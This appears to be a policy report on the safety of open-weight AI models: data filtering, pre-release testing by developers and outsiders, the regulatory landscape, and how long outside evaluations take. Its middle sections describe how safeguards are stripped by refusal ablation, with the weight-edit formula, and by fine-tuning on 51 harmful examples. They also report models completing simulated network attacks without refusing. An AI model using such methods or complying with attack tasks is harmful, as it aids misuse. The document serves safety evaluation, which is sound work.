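Studies from 2026 suggest that data filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, at least among small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping the rest of biology.

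Researchers marked individual tokens as medical and kept the model from learning to predict them, instead of dropping whole documents. A history article with one paragraph on surgery would lose only the surgery. This method removed as much medical ability as dropping documents did, with less damage to the model's ability in biology. The largest model trained this way was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents dropped, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

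Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did.

Filtering takes knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, as well as from attackers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to avoid this by storing knowledge of each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, in a small, removable module. During training, all virology text updates the virology module, but only some of it updates the shared part of the model. A developer could then delete the module before publishing the weights and offer the complete model to vetted researchers.

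In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the data. One training run produced a model that could replace five separately filtered ones, with a fifth of the training compute. However, the team tested the method only against an attacker with about half a million tokens of hazardous text, roughly 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that an attacker with more text could recover part of what they removed.

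Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models. Filtering removed more ability from larger models, and restoring that ability took more resources. They think the resources required could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown this. DeepSeek R1 is nearly 100 times the size of the largest model in any of these controlled experiments.

### Who did the work, and who could do it at full scale

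*Deep Ignorance* needed a non-profit, a government institute and several sources of computing power. Of its ten authors, three were at EleutherAI and seven at AISI, two of whom were also at Oxford. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, partly supported by a Cambridge fellowship, led the filtering and training. Stephen Casper of AISI led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards. The team developed the filters on processors donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and ran the attacks on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. It did the main training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000.

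A non-profit could not easily repeat this with a frontier model. One training run took about 15,600 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $63,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for the same chip. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $6 million, and a fair comparison needs at least two such models. Many leading open models are even larger than that.

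EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power. Researchers with company ties have since done much of that work. Rathi works at both Anthropic and Stanford, and Roland's team combined staff from the company AE Studio with Anthropic researchers. Public computing also helped Maiwald and colleagues, who used Isambard's newer AI system.

Testing other people's safeguards is cheaper, and outsiders have done well at it. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI led *TamperBench*, using computers lent by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. But outsiders cannot filter the training data of a model that already exists. They can develop and publish a filter, which a developer then has to use before the next training run.

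### Have major developers adopted it?

Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies already do basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. All three are American, while Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. EleutherAI notes that developers who mention filtering do not say how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made. One participant in a LessWrong discussion on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* had seen little about filtering from developers of open models, though that is weak evidence about what they do in private.

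The clearest examples come from biology. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of two open models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left out large sets of viral data. For general-purpose models, there is no good public evidence that a major developer has used the *Deep Ignorance* filter or anything as thorough.

The extra computing is unlikely to be the main reason, since the filter added less than 1%. A developer might worry more about making its model worse at legitimate biology, or about finding out only at the end of a long training run that the filter had failed. EleutherAI says companies keep their training methods private to protect their competitive position and avoid copyright lawsuits, so even a company that filters thoroughly may not give outsiders enough information to check its filtering.

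## Do the makers of open models test them before release?

Makers of open models often report how frequently a finished model refuses harmful requests. Far fewer report what it can do after someone has trained those refusals away, although anyone with the weights can do that cheaply. Since 2025, a few companies have also attacked their own models before release or delayed releasing the weights.

### What developers publish

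Most of the evidence comes from technical reports and model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model can do and how they tested it. Casper and colleagues read these documents for ten language models. They selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) in 2025, and took the most downloaded model from each as of 15 October that year. The list therefore represents popular models more than strong ones. It includes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but also LLaDA-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters.

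For each model, they looked for five practices that could make an open-weight release safer and noted how much the developer had written about each.

| Practice | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Curating the training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
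| Making copies of the model traceable | 0 of 10 |

Most of the six mentions of data curation are short. Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM gave it a section for Granite 3.3. Some of these passages describe safety training late in development, which is easier to undo than filtering the data at the start. The team also looked at image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. Only the documents for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x mentioned curating data for safety, and none mentioned any of the other four practices.

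Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean "not done". Developers may have skipped the tests, run them without writing them up, or lacked good methods. The researchers recorded how much developers wrote, not how good the work was. They also left out separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because anyone running the weights can switch those off. Silence about tampering tests is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI, the only company that reported them, had fairly reassuring results. A company with alarming results would have had a reason not to publish them, and in this table it would look the same as a company that never ran the test.

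A newer and larger review from the American research institute RAND found much the same. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It argues that most existing tests suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open weights, so it proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches. One of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

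The team published these criteria in May 2026, after every model in the sample had come out, so no developer could have set out to meet them. That helps explain why only one family met all four, but it does less to excuse the majority that met none. The two reviews are also not fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both.

Individual companies' records show the same pattern. In mid-2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta reported testing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 contained a brief check of how the model handled questions about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations of R1. A peer-reviewed paper on R1, which Tse and colleagues now cite as an example of good documentation,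 appeared in *Nature* that September, eight months after the model was released for download.

A company that has a safety policy may not show how it applied the policy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta released its most advanced models at the time with open weights but did not publish an assessment of them against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

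### What refusal tests miss

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the non-profit FAR.AI, built software to measure how much danger a model's refusals conceal. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two rates:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × rate of compliance with harmful requests

They measure this for the released model, remove its safeguards and measure it again. The increase is the "safety gap".

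To measure accuracy, they use WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, from which *Deep Ignorance* took its biology questions. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also reads the probability the model assigns to each option, so it gets an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal. To measure compliance, the team had one language model write 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another model judges whether each reply complies.

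The software can remove safeguards by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. It can also do so without any training, by a method called refusal ablation. This starts by averaging the model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *r*, that marks refusal inside the model. The software then replaces every weight matrix *W* that feeds into the model's running internal state with

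*W′* = *W* − (*r r*ᵀ / ‖*r*‖²) *W*

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that points along *r*. After the edit, those layers can no longer add anything in the refusal direction, so the model refuses less. The team found that ablation damaged the model's answers to ordinary questions less than fine-tuning did.

They ran these tests on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The safety gap widened as the models got larger.

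To see why this would happen, suppose a small model answers 40% of the hazardous questions correctly and a large one answers 70%, and both comply with 10% of harmful requests. Multiplying these rates gives similar scores of 0.04 and 0.07. If an attacker raises compliance to 90% in both, the scores become 0.36 and 0.63, a rise of 0.32 for the small model and 0.56 for the large one. A developer who had measured only refusals would have rated the two models equally safe.

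The measure is crude because answering multiple-choice questions is not the same as helping somebody build a weapon, and because multiplying the rates assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on harmless questions. The models are also old now. The software can strip safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight top-end processors, but it can't yet spread the work over several machines, so it can't handle many of today's leading open models. Unlike most outside groups, the developers of those models have the hardware to run a similar test.

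### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before anyone else could, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning that went beyond removing refusals. They did this because a determined attacker would change a model before using it, and they criticise earlier open-weight developers for estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts.

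Wallace and colleagues concentrated on biology and hacking. For both, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a good score. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. For hacking, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

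They then compared the altered models with other open and closed ones. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability in both areas. The margin was sometimes narrow. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss, and the best models on the test came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. Zhang notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its own study that the release could add some new biological capability.

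Several outside groups, including METR (2025), which tests and reviews frontier models, advised OpenAI on the study's method before the release. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR classed six as urgent and, after reading the published study, believed that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six. In one, METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. The "High" rating could depend on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which performance had not already passed the baseline.

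This remains the most demanding published test of an open-weight model by its own developer, but the comparison with o3 has a weakness. OpenAI could monitor users of o3 but not those of gpt-oss, which by late 2025 had more than three million downloads a month. Tse and colleagues argue that, because its users can't be monitored, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. By their reasoning, scoring slightly below o3 does not show that gpt-oss was as safe to release. The study also shows only what OpenAI could get out of the model with the methods of August 2025, and attackers can keep trying better methods on the same weights for years.

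### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained this skill by having the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Selected security partners tried the model first, then other users got access through Z.ai's API. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August.

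Z.ai's staged release was an advance, since no developer in Casper and colleagues' table had reported one. It gave some defenders a chance to use the model on their own systems before attackers could download it. But two weeks is a short time to find serious flaws, write fixes and persuade everyone affected to install them. Z.ai also announced how long the delay would be while the evaluation was still under way, and it released the weights on schedule, so it is hard to tell what finding, if any, would have stopped the release.

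OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models they consider most capable of hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this more lasting approach with Z.ai's temporary restrictions. It adds that people on both sides of the debate over open weights could cite the release in their favour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by publicly warning about open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best closed ones.

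Z.ai did attach a safety condition to the licence. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a safety review if it wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosting firms or anyone who runs the model privately, and criminals would ignore it.

A month after the release, Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer. Even so, the result suggests that the extra fortnight did not produce strong refusals. Strong refusals would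 have helped only against people who don't alter the model. When people do alter it, the model's underlying ability matters more. On 17 September, the US agency CAISI had described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Z.ai had itself advertised that ability. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists its scores on coding and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. A high score on such a test can attract users, but it also suggests that the model could help attackers.

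### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, the American company founded by Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the company also announced a smaller version, Inkling-Small, but held back the weights until it had finished testing them. The company later explained how it had decided the two models were safe to release.

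Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of tests run by the company's own staff. The first tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. The second tested how they responded to direct requests for harmful content. The third mixed harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and sound.

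Four outside organisations had access to the models before the release. Scale AI looked for ways to make the models break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that a model could detect that it was being tested.

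Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. These versions provided no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to other open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of models people could already download.

Thinking Machines ran a broader set of tests than OpenAI described for gpt-oss and involved more outsiders, but its attack on the model was milder. It removed the model's refusals and measured what the model could then do, while OpenAI also trained its model to get better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines was in effect simulating an attacker who wants a compliant model, and OpenAI one with the skill and money to build a model specialized in those fields.

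Zhang thinks developers should state such assumptions before they test. He proposes describing the imagined attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without this description, a reader can't tell whether "no new risk" refers to attacks by an amateur or by a well-funded laboratory.

Thinking Machines' explanation also gives few figures, with no scores for Inkling or the models it was compared with. Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. The company says its approach is not a complete release standard and has promised a fuller one that includes the conditions under which it would stop a release. It based its decision to release Inkling on estimates of worst-case and marginal risk, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists estimating these risks among the problems it wants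 outsiders to help solve.

### What the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework asks

After the GLM-5.3 release, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for developers of open-weight models whose dangerous skills are close to those of the most advanced models. Because the safety gap grows with model size, Tse and colleagues think developers should estimate how dangerous a model would be without safeguards before they choose its size and train it.

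Under the framework, developers should test altered versions of the model before release by fine-tuning it, editing its weights, deleting parts of it and merging it with other models. They should also give auditors full access to its weights and internal states, and compare the model with what people can already get. After any material change to the training data, the training method, the model's design or its tools, they should retest the affected parts.

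Developers then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's refusals or trains it for harm, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues recommend choosing a zone by overall judgement rather than a formula, considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm.

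Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, but it shows how much staged release leaves to the developer's judgment. Z.ai held back the weights in August, which looks like yellow-zone treatment. Two weeks later it published them for everyone. That is green-zone treatment, which requires that even a maliciously trained version carry an acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues do not explain how Z.ai concluded that the risk was acceptable for a model it had just described as unusually capable of hacking.

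The framework is not binding on anyone, including Z.ai. It describes what developers should do, sets no penalties and says it does not offer definitive answers. It could become binding if a regulator, a hosting platform or a large customer required developers to follow it. For now, it is most useful as a public standard that others can hold Z.ai to when it releases its next model.

### Why developers test so little

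Testing takes time, and Hugging Face estimates that people actively use a typical open model for only six weeks. Z.ai's two-week delay equalled a third of that period. Z.ai could still offer the model through its API while it waited, but a developer without a hosting business would have had no way to offer its model during the delay.

Testing an open model before release mostly benefits people other than its developer. If criminals use the model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer the harm, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved. The developer of a closed model has more reason to care, because the abuse happens on its own servers. Customers can also take on some of the responsibility. The Next Web (2026) notes that companies that fine-tune Inkling own the result and carry its safety risk. Casper and colleagues think private developers have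 limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models. They add that researchers also have little to gain from this work, since enough effort eventually defeats every technical safeguard.

Developers also have a reason not to test, since without a test they have no bad result to explain. A developer that finds its model dangerous must either shelve an expensive product or release it knowing that the evidence could come out later.

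A developer could spend heavily on good tests and still not know whether to release a model. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

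Open developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single misuse could end openness, which would hurt careful and careless companies alike. But each company can hope that the others will do the testing. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If only one company holds back, it loses users and may not make anyone safer.

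### "It adds nothing new"

Developers respond to these criticisms by arguing that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the extra risk it adds to what people could do without it. They say that holding back a model protects nobody if criminals can already download an equally capable one. Bengio and colleagues also reported in January 2025 that experts broadly agreed on judging open releases this way. This approach is also a reason not to burden the thousands of people who publish small models with tests meant for DeepSeek or Z.ai.

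Saying that a new model is no more dangerous than its rivals is reassuring only if someone knows how dangerous the rivals are, and RAND's findings suggest that their makers often haven't published that information. Zhang adds that developers would need to use the same baseline for their results to be comparable, which is often difficult to establish.

The baseline also moves. If each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk rises a great deal. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They don't say who should act if the trend looks bad but no single release does.

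A related reply is that a model below the frontier needs less testing. Thinking Machines used this argument for Inkling. Tse and colleagues accept a version of it and would require only simplified evaluation for models well below the closed frontier, but the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed it. This seems reasonable as long as someone checks how the model compares with the frontier in each dangerous skill, because a model can be average overall but very good at hacking.

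This reply is getting harder for the leading open developers to use. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a widely used index of general ability, about the same as closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

Companies also argue that openness itself makes models safer. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* says that a broad community can find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards for them. This work can happen only after release, so it does not replace testing beforehand.

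### What the law requires

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act has imposed legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, including a requirement that providers of the most advanced models evaluate them (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*). A developer that publishes a model's weights and basic information about it under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence with special terms for large companies, such as the one for GLM-5.3, might not qualify for this exemption.

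This relief does not extend to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, even if the weights are open. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number by multiplying the parameters a model uses at each step by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Willison gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens for Inkling, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. Most of the three million models on Hugging Face are far below it.

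Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models, because developers can't easily monitor these models after release.

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider, with the duties that involves. Tse and colleagues say this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines suggest asking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. That would cover a company that retrains a model on a huge scale, but not a person who removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 51 examples, even though the second change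 may increase the danger more.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its availability in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of fines gives companies that do business in Europe a reason to test before release, but it does little to deter anonymous uploaders.

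Legislators elsewhere mostly require less. California requires frontier developers to publish how they manage risks, and Zhang finds that governments have generally required transparency about safety practices rather than particular technical measures. The US federal government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

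Chinese rules matter most for the strongest open models, since Chinese companies make most of them. In September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that model developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. They attribute some of this to version 2.0, so these recommendations may not be new. Both versions are guidance, not law. China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

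## How soon after release do outsiders test open models, and how well?

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released at least five main versions of its Kimi model between November 2025 and October 2026. Outsiders published test results for one of them within a week of its release and for another only after two months or more. Outsiders probably test Kimi sooner or more thoroughly than most open models, because governments and researchers focus more on the leading ones.

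### Four Kimi models and their testers

Moonshot released K2 Thinking, with its weights, on 6 November 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated it that month on hacking, programming, science, mathematics and political censorship, and published a short summary on 12 December. K2 Thinking succeeded 50.5% of the time on CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about exploiting known software flaws, compared with 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 40% on Cybench, another set of hacking problems, level with V3.1 and below OpenAI's older open-weight model, gpt-oss. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese government's talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English. CAISI published nothing on whether the model refused dangerous requests, what it knew about biological weapons, or whether it would act against its users.

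Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026 without a safety evaluation. Outside researchers published one in April, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). They found that K2.5 came close to the leading closed models of the time on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but refused far fewer dangerous requests. They also tested hacking, misalignment and censorship, covering more kinds of risk than CAISI had for K2 Thinking.

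Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and offered it through its own service, promising the weights by 27 July. On launch day Fortune (2026) called K3 a "Mythos-level model", comparing it to the Anthropic model known for its hacking skill. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well below that level.

One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Testers give the model a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then score how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The Decoder reports that the leading US models averaged 76%. Those models took full control in an average of 20 tasks, while K3 did not do so in any.

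The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best US models to step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in.

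They called the work preliminary and blamed K3's "hosting setup" for the small number of tests. CAISI normally combines results from many tests into one scale by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. K3's position came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than other models' positions. The assessment covered only hacking risks.

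Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the first, a small company network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of that network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

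The results support the claim that the two models are roughly equal at hacking these networks, none of which had active defenders. With so few attempts, K3.1 Pro's one extra success is no evidence that it is better. Each successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

### Testing lag compared with the release cycle

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. But it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the public version can't have appeared before then.

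| Model | Release | Weights | Outside results | Testing lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Same day | Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, April 2026 | At least 64 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Same day | CAISI, July 2026 | At least 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 days (4 days before the weights) |
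| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August | CAISI, 17 September 2026 | 34 days (20 after the weights) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | November | UK AISI, 8 December 2026 | 38 to 68 days |

These figures depend on what counts as a substantial evaluation. Results on K3's hacking ability were available seven days after release, but results on its honesty and knowledge of biology came out on 10 August at the earliest, when one independent auditor published its findings. Smaller tests of the other models may also have come out earlier than those in the table.

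Moonshot released a new model about every 12 weeks. K2.5 came 82 days after K2 Thinking. K2.6 followed 83 days later, on 20 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026), and K3 came 87 days after that. CAISI's results on K2 Thinking appeared almost halfway through that model's 82 days as Moonshot's newest. The K2.5 study appeared at most 19 days before K2.6 replaced K2.5. That was also after the six weeks or so in which people actively use a typical open model.

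Testers can also skip a version. For its July comparison, AISI chose the two open models it thought most likely to lead in hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and left out K2.6. This makes sense for a team with limited time, but companies may keep using the untested version for months.

The capability lag is several times longer than the testing lag. AISI estimates it at four to seven months for hacking. Mythos 5, for example, came out in June, and the weights of an open model with similar hacking results were available in November. For general ability, CAISI has estimated a lag of six months for GLM-5.2 and, as Digital Today reports, about eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

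But the capability lag gives only a rough warning, so someone still has to test each release to see whether it has caught up. The Decoder reports that K3 scored close to Western frontier models on popular general benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking. A US official has alleged that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, which might explain the gap. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about exploiting software. If so, K3.1 Pro soon overcame that limitation.

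### What a late test can still change

Of the Kimi evaluations, only K3's came out early enough for Moonshot to stop or change the release of the weights. It was published four days before the planned release. Moonshot released the weights as scheduled, although the institutes had reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking.

Moonshot had at least ten weeks to act on that finding before it released K3.1 Pro, which also refused nothing in AISI's hacking tests. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused to develop an exploit, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later judged that GLM-5.3 had come out "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Z.ai had little time to respond, because CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 report only five weeks before GLM-5.3's launch. There is no sign in either case that outside results made the next model safer. The developers may have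 made other, unannounced changes, but the weakness that testers had reported was still there.

Late tests are more useful to others than to the developer. Even after the weights are released, a company choosing a model to run its customer service can use the results to see which ones are easy to hijack. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for this by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read. None of the 31 publicly available attacks it tried ever took control of the model.

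Defenders benefit most from tests that show which attacks have become cheap and available to everyone. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Organisations can use such a forecast to decide how quickly to replace old systems. They would need to replace them anyway, but a test showing that a downloadable model can break into a network with standard protections makes the expense easier to justify.

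Governments also make better decisions with quick test results, even rough ones. When K3 appeared, Fortune wrote that it might lead the US government either to loosen its controls on American models or to act against Chinese developers. A week later, officials could see that K3's exploits were much weaker than its general scores suggested.

Several developers now offer a model through their own service before they publish its weights. The gap was 11 days for K3 and 14 days for GLM-5.3. In that short time, outside tests could still affect the release, but only if the developer gives testers proper access and is willing to delay publishing the weights.

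### Hosted and downloaded models

A model can behave differently depending on who runs it. A hosting company may put a filter in front of the model, switch off its reasoning or compress its weights to save money. These changes affect people who use the hosted copy, but an attacker who downloads the weights can avoid them.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it controlled. It used the same compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer its users. To check for mistakes in its setup, it repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got matching results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

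This report is a good standard for judging the K3 assessment. In 21 pages, CAISI covered GLM-5.2's general ability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and refusals in two dangerous subjects. It found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks that did not sound malicious. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look much better than they were. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

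Even so, CAISI did not test a copy trained to stop refusing requests. It describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. On biology questions, it measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore don't show how much an altered GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a pathogen.

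The institutes have not always tested downloaded copies. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that AISI ran K3.1 Pro as released, through an API, although the weights were public by the time AISI published its results. This mattered little for hacking, because the model did everything the testers asked, but it would matter a lot in a subject where a model or its host refuses requests.

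Scores can also differ between two official tests of the same weights. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment of K3. This 2.6-point difference is small compared with the gap between K3 and the leading US models, but it is about a third as large as K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

### An audit by one person

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covered many of the things that the institutes had left out. Agarwal published it under the name Anzen Research on 10 August, two weeks after the weights were released. He tested K3 for misalignment, honesty, refusals, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and knowledge of dangerous subjects.

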